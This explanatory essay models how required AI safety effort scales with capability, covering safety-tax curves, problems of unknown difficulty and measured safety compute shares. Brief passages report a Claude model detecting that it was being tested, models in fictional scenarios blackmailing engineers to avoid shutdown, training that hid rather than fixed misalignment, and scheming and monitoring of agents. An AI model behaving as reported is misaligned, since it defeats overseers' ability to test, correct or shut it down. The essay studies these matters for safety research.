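# How Much Safety Effort Does More Capable AI Require? The Functional Forms and What They Imply

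## What is a safety requirement, and how can it depend on capability?

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, above all catastrophes that humanity could not undo. Much of it is alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably try to do what people want. Charities, governments and AI companies fund this work, and some of them would like to know what another million dollars would achieve. To estimate that, they have to assume how much safety work is enough and how that amount changes as AI systems become more capable. Someone who thinks the amount stays fixed will value research very differently from someone who thinks it grows with every new model.

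Some people in the field speak of solving alignment, as if it were a puzzle that someone will eventually solve, after which the work can stop. Others speak of a safety tax, a share of their resources that developers must put into safety for as long as they build AI. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) shows that both ideas fit on one graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and the safety effort needed to avert the danger on the vertical axis. If the problem has a clean solution, the curve climbs until someone finds it and then stays flat. If it has no such solution, the curve keeps climbing. There are also many possible shapes between these two.

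Capability, C, is how powerful AI systems are. Unless otherwise noted, C means the cumulative effort people have invested in making them powerful. Safety effort, S, is the cumulative work, money or computing power people have devoted to making AI safe. Required safety effort, R(C), is the value of S that keeps the risk of catastrophe at a chosen level when capability is C. The safety tax is R(C) divided by C, so a tax of 10% means that safety requires a total of ten cents for every dollar spent on capability to date. The marginal value of safety effort is how much one more unit of it reduces the probability of catastrophe. This value depends heavily on the shape of R(C).

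The tax metaphor is older than the graph. Wiktionary's entry on *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its owner wants and making it as competent as possible. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry on *alignment tax* treats "safety tax" as a synonym and reports Christiano's two remedies, which are to get developers to pay the tax or to do research that makes it smaller. The entry on the discussion site LessWrong describes the two extremes. Either alignment doesn't reduce performance at all, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, or it eliminates performance entirely, so an aligned system is useless.

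But Christiano's tax falls on a particular system, while Cotton-Barratt's is a ratio between two running totals for a whole technology. An aligned model might lose no performance even though the research behind it was very expensive, in which case Christiano's tax is zero and Cotton-Barratt's is large.

### Three curves and a staircase

The simplest family of curves that covers the main possibilities is

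R(C) = D × C^κ

Here D, the difficulty, is the effort needed when C equals 1. Nobody knows its value. The exponent κ (kappa) is the percentage by which the requirement rises when capability rises by one percent. The table gives the main cases, along with the step form, which no single exponent describes.

| Form | Requirement | R after a tenfold rise in C | Safety tax after the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
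| Fixed threshold | κ = 0, so R = D | Unchanged | One tenth of its old value |
| Proportional | κ = 1, so R = D × C | 10 times as large | Unchanged |
| Faster than capability | κ = 1.5 | About 32 times as large | About 3.2 times as large |
| Faster than capability | κ = 2 | 100 times as large | 10 times as large |
| Step | Flat within a range of C, with jumps at certain levels | Unchanged if the rise crosses no jump; otherwise larger by the jumps it crosses | One tenth of its old value if the rise crosses no jump; otherwise higher than that |

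Exponents between 0 and 1 are also possible. With κ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in capability requires about 3.2 times the safety effort, so total effort grows but effort per unit of capability falls. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which sets out a framework for measuring such relations in AI models, classifies possible worlds similarly. It defines "alignment burden" as the amount of a specified resource that a specified method needs to bring a model of a given capability to a safety target. Scaling up helps if the exponent is below 1, alignment keeps pace if it is near 1, and "alignment debt" accumulates if it is above 1.

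Because S and C are running totals, the tax is an average over the past, and the rate on the next dollar can differ. Differentiating the formula shows that each extra unit of capability effort raises the requirement by κ × R(C)/C. If the tax so far has been 10%, the next dollar of capability work requires another ten cents of safety work under a proportional requirement, twenty cents if κ = 2, and nothing under a fixed threshold that developers have already met.

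The curve also shows how capable a system can safely be, given the safety work already done. Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) distinguishes a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, from its "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. In the notation above, the range extends to (S/D)^(1/κ), so doubling safety effort doubles the range if κ = 1 but extends it by only 41% if κ = 2.

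Under the fixed threshold, a system of any capability is unsafe until S reaches D and safe from then on. Taken literally, this makes even a pocket calculator dangerous while S is below D, so the fixed form only makes sense for systems powerful enough to pose a threat.

### Inputs and levels

So far C and S have been inputs (money, researcher-years, compute). One could instead measure results, such as how well a model performs or how rarely it misbehaves. Cotton-Barratt prefers inputs because both axes then share a unit, which makes their ratio meaningful. A tax of 10% would be meaningless if capability were measured in exam scores and safety in bugs fixed. The drawback of using inputs is that the exponent then depends on how efficiently each kind of effort produces results, as well as on how dangerous AI is.

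A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the level of safety reached is S^a, that the level of capability reached is C^b, and that the two levels must stay in a constant ratio k. Then S^a = k × C^b, which gives

S = k^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

and so κ = b/a. If both kinds of research have the same returns, a requirement that is proportional in levels is proportional in inputs as well. If safety research has steeper diminishing returns, say a = 1/2 against b = 1, then κ = 2, and a tenfold rise in capability effort calls for a hundredfold rise in safety effort. So one person may hold that safety must keep pace with capability, another that safety spending must grow as the square of capability spending, and the two may agree completely about the world.

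*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, separates inputs from levels in this way. The input is the share of research that goes to safety, and the level is a stock of safety knowledge. Quadrupling the share makes the stock grow only 1.5 times as fast. Each added unit of knowledge multiplies the hazard rate (the probability per unit of time that catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet) by 1/e, or about 0.37. Suppose the danger before any safety work rises tenfold whenever capability does. Holding the hazard rate steady then requires protection that is ten times as strong, so the requirement looks proportional to capability. But strengthening protection tenfold takes only 2.3 more units of knowledge each time (the natural logarithm of 10), so the requirement seems barely to grow when it is measured in knowledge.

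In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost about 5 to 20% as much as GPT-3 itself. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger or smaller to a similar degree would have taken about the same effort. This is a fixed requirement in working hours, but a shrinking tax as a share of growing budgets. Leike also considered whether every new generation of models might need a fixed amount of new alignment work. If each generation costs ten times as much as the one before, the total requirement grows linearly with the number of generations but only logarithmically with spending on capability.

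The InstructGPT figure covers only development costs. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates these from delays before deployment and from losses of performance, which can be measured by the extra computation needed to restore the lost quality. If an aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the performance tax is 100%, and every query requires the extra computation, even long after the research has ended. Leike's evidence for a flat requirement also comes from only one family of methods on models of one era, and Leike expected those methods to stop working once models could do tasks that humans struggle to evaluate.

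### Once-and-done problems, ongoing problems and the peak

Cotton-Barratt calls a problem "once-and-done" if a solution, once found, takes little effort to apply from then on. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals this way, and fire-resistant materials did the same for building fires, even in buildings much larger than anyone first had in mind. Computer security is the standard example of an ongoing problem, since each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Neither kind of example fits its category perfectly, because error-correcting codes always carry a small loss of efficiency, and individual security holes often have clean fixes.

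A hybrid is therefore more natural, with a large one-time effort plus a small ongoing effort proportional to capability, or R(C) = A + b × C. If A = 100 and b = 0.01, the requirement at C = 100 is 101, which is a tax of 101%. The tax falls to 11% at C = 1,000 and 1.1% at C = 100,000, but never below 1%. Safety would therefore look like a problem to be solved once at first, and only later like a small permanent tax.

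Even "solving" alignment need not imply a flat curve. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith counts the problem as solved when people have built superintelligent AI agents (agents vastly better than human experts at nearly every cognitive task), can safely use their main abilities, and have avoided losing control. This definition does not include "safety at all scales", the ability to continue safely to the most powerful systems that physics and engineering allow. More work may remain, and Carlsmith hopes that safe superintelligent systems would help do it.

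For a dangerous technology as a whole, Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to rise to a peak, then fall and settle at a constant rate, the asymptote. A powerless technology needs almost no safety work. A fully mature one needs only the steady work of using it safely, because there are no general discoveries left to make about performance or safety. In between, developers must do the research to discover protective measures as well as implement them, which should push the tax above its final rate.

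This argument about shape is plausible, but it doesn't establish how high the peak is or where it falls. Cotton-Barratt guesses that for AI it falls in the period of mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. There may also be no peak, because if safety research finishes before efficiency research does, the tax may never exceed its final rate.

A formula with one constant exponent cannot produce such a hump, because D × C^(κ−1) always rises, always falls or stays level. Letting κ vary along the curve solves this. κ is above 1 while the tax rises, equals 1 at the peak, drops below 1 as the tax falls and returns to 1 as the tax levels off. Two people who disagree about κ may be thinking of different parts of the curve.

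Cotton-Barratt is interested in the peak because developers and governments have to coordinate to meet it. Its height probably matters most. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to sustain, while a requirement of a thousand times the capability effort would require very serious coordination. A sudden peak is harder to meet than a gradual one, and just after a large jump in capability, nearly all new work might have to be safety work for a while. How long the peak lasts and where the tax finally settles matter less.

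### Degrees of risk, and what one curve leaves out

Some risk always remains, and more safety effort can usually reduce it, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve between safe and unsafe with a set of contours, each joining points of equal risk. In the power-law version, each contour has its own D, and on logarithmic axes the contours are parallel straight lines with slope κ. The contours are close together when engineers understand a hazard well, and a little extra redundancy then takes a system from risky to safe. When nobody knows how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI, the contours are far apart, so doubling the safety effort lowers the risk only somewhat, whatever the value of κ.

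Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that treating capability and safety as single numbers is a simplification. If a new technical approach replaces the one that safety researchers have been studying, some of their work may no longer apply, even though S on the graph has not fallen. Carlsmith makes the same point about capability and suggests thinking of a space with many dimensions, containing unsafe regions that developers could sometimes steer around. The standard that the most advanced systems must meet may also differ from the minimum that everyone else must meet. The tax need not fall evenly on everything an AI does. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) suggests that reserving expensive, specialised agents for the under 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk might capture much of the available benefit, so a very high tax on those tasks could be a low tax overall.

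The model's treatment of timing is harder to fix. R(C) is a total, so a researcher-year counts the same no matter when it happens. But some safety work may be impossible to begin before AI reaches a certain level of capability, and some may need years of thought that extra staff cannot shorten. In either case, S can exceed R(C) before the necessary work is done.

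## What follows if alignment is a problem of fixed size?

Under a fixed threshold, safety takes D units of effort however capable AI becomes. If everyone knew D, it would be easy to value research. Suppose D is 1,000 researcher-years. A field that stops at 999 has achieved nothing, and anything it does after 1,000 is waste, so only the researcher-year that takes the total from 999 to 1,000 has any marginal value.

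In that case, a donor needs to know how much everyone else will contribute. If D is 1,000 and the others will stop at 900, a donation of 100 solves the problem and anything smaller achieves nothing. If the others will reach 1,000 anyway, no further donation matters. Some real projects, such as building a bridge, are like this. A half-built bridge carries no traffic, and the engineers know roughly what the other half will cost. But nobody knows D for alignment, even roughly, which changes the donor's calculation.

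### From a cliff to a curve

Cotton-Barratt worked out the consequences in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, whose examples include fusion power and writing down a concrete description of human values. The essay still assumes a cliff, where D units of work solve the problem completely and anything less doesn't solve it at all. But someone who doesn't know D can only give a probability that the work done so far is enough, and this probability rises smoothly as effort accumulates, even though the problem itself still has a cliff.

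The shape of the curve depends on what one believes about D. Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to an order of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for such problems is that no range from X to 10X should hold more than 30% of the probability. The log-uniform distribution is a simple one that can pass this test. It runs from a lowest plausible difficulty x to a highest plausible difficulty y, and every doubling in between is equally likely to contain D. For example, D is as likely to lie between 20 and 40 as between 20,000 and 40,000.

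The logarithm of D is then spread evenly over an interval of length ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. By the time people have put in z units, they have covered the part of that interval from ln x to ln z. Therefore

Chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The slope of this curve is the chance that one more unit brings success:

1 / (z × ln(y/x))

That is the estimate before any work begins. If people have already put in z units and the problem is still unsolved, D must be larger than z. The part of the distribution below z drops out, and the rest has to be scaled up so that it sums to one. This means dividing by the chance that D was above z in the first place, which is ln(y/z)/ln(y/x), and the result is

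1 / (z × ln(y/z))

If x = 10, y = 100,000 and z = 1,000, the range covers four factors of ten with 25% of the probability in each, so it passes the test. An effort of 1,000 is halfway along the range on a logarithmic scale and gives a 50% chance of success. Each doubling adds ln 2/ln 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points, whether it goes from 100 to 200 or from 20,000 to 40,000. At 1,000, one more unit adds about 0.011 percentage points, or 0.022 once people know that the first 1,000 units have failed. The figure doubles because the failure rules out half of the probability, and the remaining half is rescaled to total 100%.

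Another version of the model sets no upper limit on the problem's size. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should arguably have a prior with no preferred scale, which means a power law. After z units without success, this gives a Pareto distribution, under which the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z. A small value of the shape parameter α gives the distribution a thick tail, so very large difficulties remain likely. The table compares the two models, with α set to 0.217 so that they agree at z = 1,000.

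| Effort so far (z) | Chance of success by then, log-uniform | Next unit, judged before work began | Next unit, given failure so far | Next unit, given failure so far, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 0.109 points | 0.145 points | 0.217 points |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.011 points | 0.022 points | 0.022 points |
| 10,000 | 75% | 0.0011 points | 0.0043 points | 0.0022 points |
| 50,000 | 92% | 0.0002 points | 0.0029 points | 0.0004 points |

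The models diverge near the upper limit. The log-uniform model assumes that D is at most 100,000, so as failures accumulate, the remaining probability is concentrated in a shrinking range. Beyond about 37,000 units (y divided by e), the chance of success per unit starts to rise again, and by 90,000 it is back to 0.011 percentage points. This rise is not a credible forecast about alignment, because researchers who had failed for that long would start to doubt the upper limit. The Pareto model avoids this problem, but α is hard to guess. Cotton-Barratt suspects that people can more easily name a plausible upper limit.

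Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen originally proposed the Pareto model for the time until people can see clearly how much progress remains before artificial general intelligence. *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that work, concludes that a Pareto distribution puts much more weight on short-term strategies than a normal distribution with the same median. Likewise, a skewed distribution for safety effort gives a real chance that the problem is easy, and so makes early work more valuable than a normal distribution would.

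### Why neglected problems look attractive

Both models have z in the denominator. If two problems are alike except that one has received 1,000 units of work and the other 100,000, the next unit does roughly a hundred times as much good on the first. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt writes the value of a unit as kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner and k is a measure of tractability:

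k = θ × p / ln(y/z)

Here p is the probability of success by the time the total reaches y, and θ corrects for problems that the log-uniform model fits badly. People know least about y, the upper limit on how hard alignment might be, but it appears inside a logarithm, so raising y/z from 100 to 10,000 only halves the result. A mistake of a factor of 100 about how much work people have already done changes the result a hundredfold.

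*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* turns this into a quick formula for benefit per dollar, p × B / (R₀ × ln(y/z)), where p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y, z is the spending to date, R₀ is current annual spending and B is the annual benefit. The formula gives $22 of benefit per dollar for nuclear fusion, assuming $5 billion a year of spending, $1,000 billion a year of benefit and a 50% chance of success by a hundred times the spending to date. The post limits the formula to problems that people could plausibly solve within a decade or two.

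Fusion brings benefits every year after someone solves it, so an extra dollar is valuable because it brings that date forward. With dangerous AI, what matters is whether total effort passes D before a deadline, so the z in the formula's denominator should be the total the field will have reached by then. If the field has put in 1,000 units without success and will reach 10,000 by the deadline, an extra unit adds 1/(10,000 × ln 100), or about 0.002 percentage points, a tenth of the earlier figure. A problem that is neglected today can be crowded by its deadline, which is one reason Cotton-Barratt later compared the value of preparing for AI that arrives soon and AI that arrives late.

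Logarithmic returns can also arise without uncertainty about a threshold. In an essay on whole fields of research, Cotton-Barratt imagines many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and whose benefits are unrelated to their difficulty. Researchers who start with the easiest solve about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, but each batch takes ten times as much effort as the one before. Each doubling of effort then yields about the same benefit. The pattern roughly holds even if researchers work on all the problems in parallel. In a simulated field of 200 problems, doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.9, where exactly logarithmic returns would give 2. With only 100 problems, the factor was 1.4.

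A funder can expect some return on almost every grant in a field of many useful problems, but if the field has a single threshold, all the return comes from one grant. Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model when one discovery outweighs the rest, which may be true of alignment if most of the difficulty lies in one sub-question.

### What the formula leaves out

The model assumes that the task is possible. Cotton-Barratt conceded this in the comments on the Global Priorities Project essay, after a reader asked how long one should expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it works. If the task is possible only with probability p, the value of working on it is p times what it would be if the task were certainly possible. This p has to be a current estimate, because failure is also evidence that the task is impossible. Someone who starts out 80% confident that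 alignment is possible, and then sees 1,000 units fail in the example above, should be only 67% confident. The next unit is then worth about 0.014 points instead of 0.022.

Some tasks also require a minimum amount of work. If a problem contains a predictable part that takes 1,000 units, 50 units won't solve it, even with luck. This is less damaging than it sounds, because early work still brings the total closer to D. The minimum becomes a serious problem when it is more than anyone can do before the deadline, in which case θ should be close to zero.

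The hardest omission to repair is that people may not know when the problem is solved and they can stop. Updating on failure doubled the value of the next unit from 0.011 to 0.022 points, but that update requires that people would have recognised success. A mathematician can usually tell when they have proved a conjecture, whereas an apparent success in alignment may be an artefact of the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 once had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's tests, but had detected when it was being tested.

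If developers can't tell when they have succeeded, they may continue work they no longer need. They may also stop before reaching D and deploy a dangerous system, believing it is safe. The threshold model includes only effort, so it leaves out this second mistake, which is probably the more harmful one.

### Tractability ranges and point estimates

People who compare charitable causes often multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness, a method known as ITN. Cotton-Barratt didn't set out to reproduce ITN, but kB/z has the same three parts. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, used logarithmic returns to argue that tractability rarely varies much. Tractability here means the expected share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, and Kwa takes 10% as a baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten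 doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to solve the same 10%. Kwa thinks few solvable problems are that intractable, since a thousand times the resources would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of establishing even a Mars colony. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved after one doubling, and such problems are rare. Most problems therefore fall within about a hundredfold range of tractability. The worked example's 7.5 percentage points per doubling is close to Kwa's baseline.

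Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible and for those where nobody has a plan of attack. Alignment might belong in the second group. One commenter cited Rob Bensinger's report that MIRI saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. Another objected that neglect is often a sign of intractability, because people tend to avoid problems they can't see how to approach. A third described logarithmic returns as "essentially an ignorance prior", which people should drop once they know something about the problem. For example, nobody had spent anything on a COVID vaccine when the disease appeared, but going from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't have given an appreciable chance of making one and distributing it to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

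Vaintrob's *ITN 201* (2025) adds that an approach can stop helping before the problem is solved. Vaintrob doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk of rogue AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable down to about zero. If so, passing D in the threshold model would remove only part of the danger, and B should be reduced to match. Vaintrob also shows how the hundredfold rule can be misused. Suppose someone widens the definition of a modest problem until solving it would be worth a thousand times as much. If tractability can have fallen by at most a factor of 100, as the rule assumes, the problem now looks at least ten times more attractive, though extra money would pay for the same work as before. Someone who redefines "alignment" as "making the arrival of advanced AI go well" can make this mistake by accident.

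*ITN 201* also lists complications with point estimates of difficulty, and the worked example shows how large the error can be. The median difficulty there is 1,000. Suppose that others will supply 900 units and a campaign could add 200. Someone who treats 1,000 as the true value will conclude that the campaign is certain to make the difference. Under the log-uniform distribution, its chance of doing so is ln(1,100/900)/ln(10,000), or about 2.2%. If others were going to supply 1,100 units, the campaign would seem worthless under the point estimate, but its chance of making the difference would still be 1.8%. Using the mean difficulty, about 10,900, would make a field that expects to reach 1,000 units seem to have no hope, although its chance of success under the distribution is 50%.

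Knowing D more precisely would make it clearer how much is at stake in each contribution. If researchers could narrow the range for D to between 500 and 2,000, the campaign's chance of being decisive would rise from 2.2% to 14%.

### Would a solution carry over to stronger systems?

All of this assumes that D stays constant as AI improves. The simplest reason to expect this is that alignment might only need to be solved once, with a general method that also works on stronger systems.

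Some small-scale evidence suggests that alignment methods carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents developed their methods on models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement held for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They had to rerun the training for each larger model, but not the research. This is what we would expect if the requirement were fixed, although a factor of 4.7 is less than one step on the logarithmic scales above, and people already knew how to measure all ten failures. Methods that the agents tuned on a single benchmark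 also didn't generalise.

The main objection is that a solution may hold only for the systems and situations it was tested on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough while people mostly chatted with models, but it was not enough once models began to act on their own. In tests using fictional scenarios, some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

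Training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like the tests, the obvious fix, cut its misalignment rate from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the training examples also included good ethical reasoning. But this kind of training did not reduce misalignment in separate audits, so it mostly made the problem harder to detect. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users who faced ethical dilemmas did as well on the tests with 1/28 of the data, and better on a broader assessment. So some methods do work beyond the cases used in training. But to rely on a fixed threshold, developers need to know that their methods will also work on systems they haven't built yet. If the safety requirement jumps at some higher level of capability, it will appear constant until a system reaches that level.

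A different argument is meant to avoid the leap. Humans might only have to align one system that is slightly better than they are at safety research. That system could align its successor, which could align the next. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors and asks whether they can also contribute to alignment. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs* calls the hoped-for condition a "Basin of Good Deference". AI systems are in the basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The first system needn't be perfect, because its successors correct its faults. D is then the effort needed to get one system into the basin.

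The correction is essential because if each generation had an independent 95% chance of aligning the next and nothing improved along the way, the chance of getting through ten generations would be only 60%. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but calls the situation unclear and worries that the basin may be very hard to reach. The analysis also mostly assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while pursuing other aims. If the AI systems get a good start, Redwood tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks above 90%, with only a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as a month.

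The study by Chen and colleagues partly supports this argument. Its automated researchers' best methods beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which humans made proposals, though the humans had no chance to revise theirs. The agents could use benchmarks to check whether they were succeeding. An AI system aligning a more capable successor would often be doing work that nobody can check so easily, and the argument depends on it doing that work reliably.

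Even if the argument succeeds, it fixes only the amount of human work. The AI systems still have to work to keep their successors safe. Redwood thinks the effort this takes could be negligible or ten times the effort that goes into capability, though it expects the figure to become small eventually. Carlsmith sets a similar condition in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, where AI-assisted safety work has to outpace or restrain AI-assisted capability work at every stage. If the systems' safety work settles at a constant percentage of their capability work, the human work required will be fixed, but the total safety work required will grow in proportion to capability.

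## What follows if safety effort must stay in proportion to capability?

Under a proportional requirement, κ is 1 and a system is safe once S reaches D × C. Dividing by C turns this into a condition on the ratio S/C, which has to reach D. D is now the required safety tax, and nobody knows its value here either. All that anyone can estimate is the probability that the current ratio is high enough:

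Chance of avoiding catastrophe = F(S/C)

F can be any function that rises with the ratio. In this ratio model, the size of the field doesn't affect risk. A field with 1,000 units of safety effort and 10,000 of capability effort has the same risk as one with 1 million and 10 million.

### The exchange rate between safety and capability

If f is the slope of F, one more unit of safety effort raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by

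f(S/C) / C

and one unit less of capability effort raises it by

f(S/C) × S / C²

At a given ratio f is constant, so if the field grows tenfold without changing the ratio, each unit of safety effort reduces risk by a tenth as much as before. Dividing one expression by the other gives an exchange rate of C/S. At a ratio of 10%, adding a dollar of safety work reduces risk as much as cutting ten dollars of capability work. At any ratio, increasing safety effort by 1% reduces risk as much as cutting capability effort by 1%.

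Suppose again that D is log-uniformly distributed over four factors of ten, but is now a tax between 0.1% and 1,000%.

| Safety effort (S) | Capability effort (C) | Ratio | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Next unit of safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 0.011 points |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% | 57.5% | 0.005 points |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 57.5% | 0.011 points |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% | 42.5% | 0.011 points |
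| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 50% | 0.001 points |

Halving capability effort helps exactly as much as doubling safety effort. The last column shows that with S at 1,000, the next unit of safety effort is worth the same whether C is 5,000 or 20,000. A higher C means that each unit raises the ratio less, but it also lowers the ratio to a range where small improvements matter more. These two effects cancel under this distribution, but would not cancel exactly under others.

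The logarithm of the ratio of safety effort (S) to capability effort (C) is a difference, ln(S/C) = ln S − ln C. On a scale where each step is a doubling of effort, a ratio of 10% means that safety is 3.3 steps behind capability, and risk depends only on the size of that gap. A model with a gap can therefore make the same claim as a model with a ratio. It makes a different claim if the gap is between raw amounts of effort, because multiplying both amounts by ten makes that gap ten times as wide. The economists Fudenberg and Koh build a model of an AI race around a gap between capability and safety, while Jensen and colleagues start from functions that turn purchased compute into safety and performance.

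In the ratio model, holding capability back helps only if safety work continues. Suppose total safety effort and total capability both double every six months. If capability work stops for a month while safety work continues as usual, the ratio of safety to capability rises by 12%, the same increase as from adding 12% to total safety effort. If both stop, the ratio doesn't change.

A project that advances both safety and capability lowers risk if it increases S by a larger percentage than it increases C. If S is 10% of C, a project that adds as much to safety as $1 of ordinary safety work lowers risk as long as it adds less to capability than $10 of ordinary capability work would.

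### What would make the requirement proportional?

Much safety work consists of checking things. A developer might have to review every line of code that AI agents write, monitor every deployment, or watch every server in a growing network for intruders. If the number of things to check grows as C^n and the effort per check grows as C^m, then κ = n + m. The requirement is proportional if, for example, the number of checks grows in step with capability effort and the effort per check stays the same. If AI reviewers reduce the effort per check over time in that example, m is negative and κ falls below 1.

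Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents partly fits this description. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that one system checks actions before agents carry them out. An analysis of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 found that this system blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. The number of automated checks grows with the number of actions. The number of human reviews can stay the same as long as the software picks out the right 50, but people then see a shrinking fraction of what the agents do.

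A fixed review cost per model doesn't produce proportionality by itself. If each generation of models costs ten times as much as the last, a tenfold rise in spending adds only one more review. To keep safety effort in proportion, each review would have to cost more than the last. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why it might. It says that larger, more capable models are more complex to interpret, and that people often discover new capabilities only after deployment. Neither reason implies an exponent of exactly 1, which proportionality requires.

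If safety work is repeated for each deployment, its total depends on how much people use AI, and use can grow more slowly than capability effort. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws on a registration statement that Anthropic filed for investors. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The true share may not have fallen, but if it did, safety work tied to paid use grew more slowly than total compute.

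### Research results can be reused

The main objection to proportionality is that safety knowledge, unlike checking, doesn't have to grow with the number of AI systems, provided that it holds for all of them. If researchers find a training method that stops models from deceiving people, developers can apply it to a hundred models without anyone having to discover it again. They still have to run the training and monitor the results.

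If most safety effort is research, the requirement will look more like a fixed threshold. If research and checking both matter, the hybrid form A + b × C fits better, and only the checking has to grow in proportion to capability.

One reply is that safety knowledge may take more and more compute to discover, even if it takes none to reuse. In Gan's model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. As in *Agreements Have a Clock*, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces every later risk, however much compute the lab has by then. But the speed of learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, so a lab that keeps safety at 5% learns no faster when its compute doubles.

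That assumption would make sense if safety researchers had to experiment on the newest models, which take more compute each year. It is probably too pessimistic for some safety work, since Chen and colleagues found that methods developed on small models also worked on somewhat larger ones. Gan also tests versions in which learning does depend on the amount of compute.

The ratio model and Gan's model give similar estimates of how much the source of extra safety compute matters. Extra safety compute raises S, and if it comes from capability research rather than from customers, it also lowers C. In the ratio model, compute from capability research is therefore more valuable than compute from customers by a fraction equal to S/C. Gan examines a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capability research and 14.8% to safety, so if the running totals have the same proportions, the fraction is about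 30%. Gan's calculation gives 25%, after accounting for the extra time safety knowledge has to accumulate and the extra months a slower lab spends exposed to danger at each level of capability.

Slowing research also makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that taking safety compute from customers does less harm than taking it from research if customers can use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute once rapid development ends. Below that figure, some of the safety compute should also come from capability research.

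### What shares have people proposed or measured?

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was a fixed amount, not a share that would grow with OpenAI's total compute. If that total doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 stock would be 1.25% of the stock four years later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised amount.

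Bengio and colleagues ask for safety funding that grows with AI spending: major technology companies and public funders should allocate at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, which they describe as comparable to funding for capabilities. This work includes reducing bias and defending against misuse as well as preventing loss of control, so the share aimed at preventing catastrophe could be well below a third. They cite estimates that 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety.

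In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of its own safety effort in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research compute from 13 to 20 July. News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, refers to. IT之家 describes it as the safety share within AI-driven research, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute used for AI-driven research.

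The 6% figure excludes work that advances both safety and capability, and the compute used to run safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. Gan adds that the figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week. A large training run that week would have lowered the share even if the safety teams did their usual amount of work.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures publications instead of compute. It uses a language model to classify each research output by its title as safety or not, then estimates how the safety share changes over time at each company. The level of that share is hard to compare across companies, because listing a paper in an index, as Google DeepMind does, isn't equivalent to featuring a post on the front page of a company website. Publication counts may also overstate safety's share of research if companies keep more of their capability research secret.

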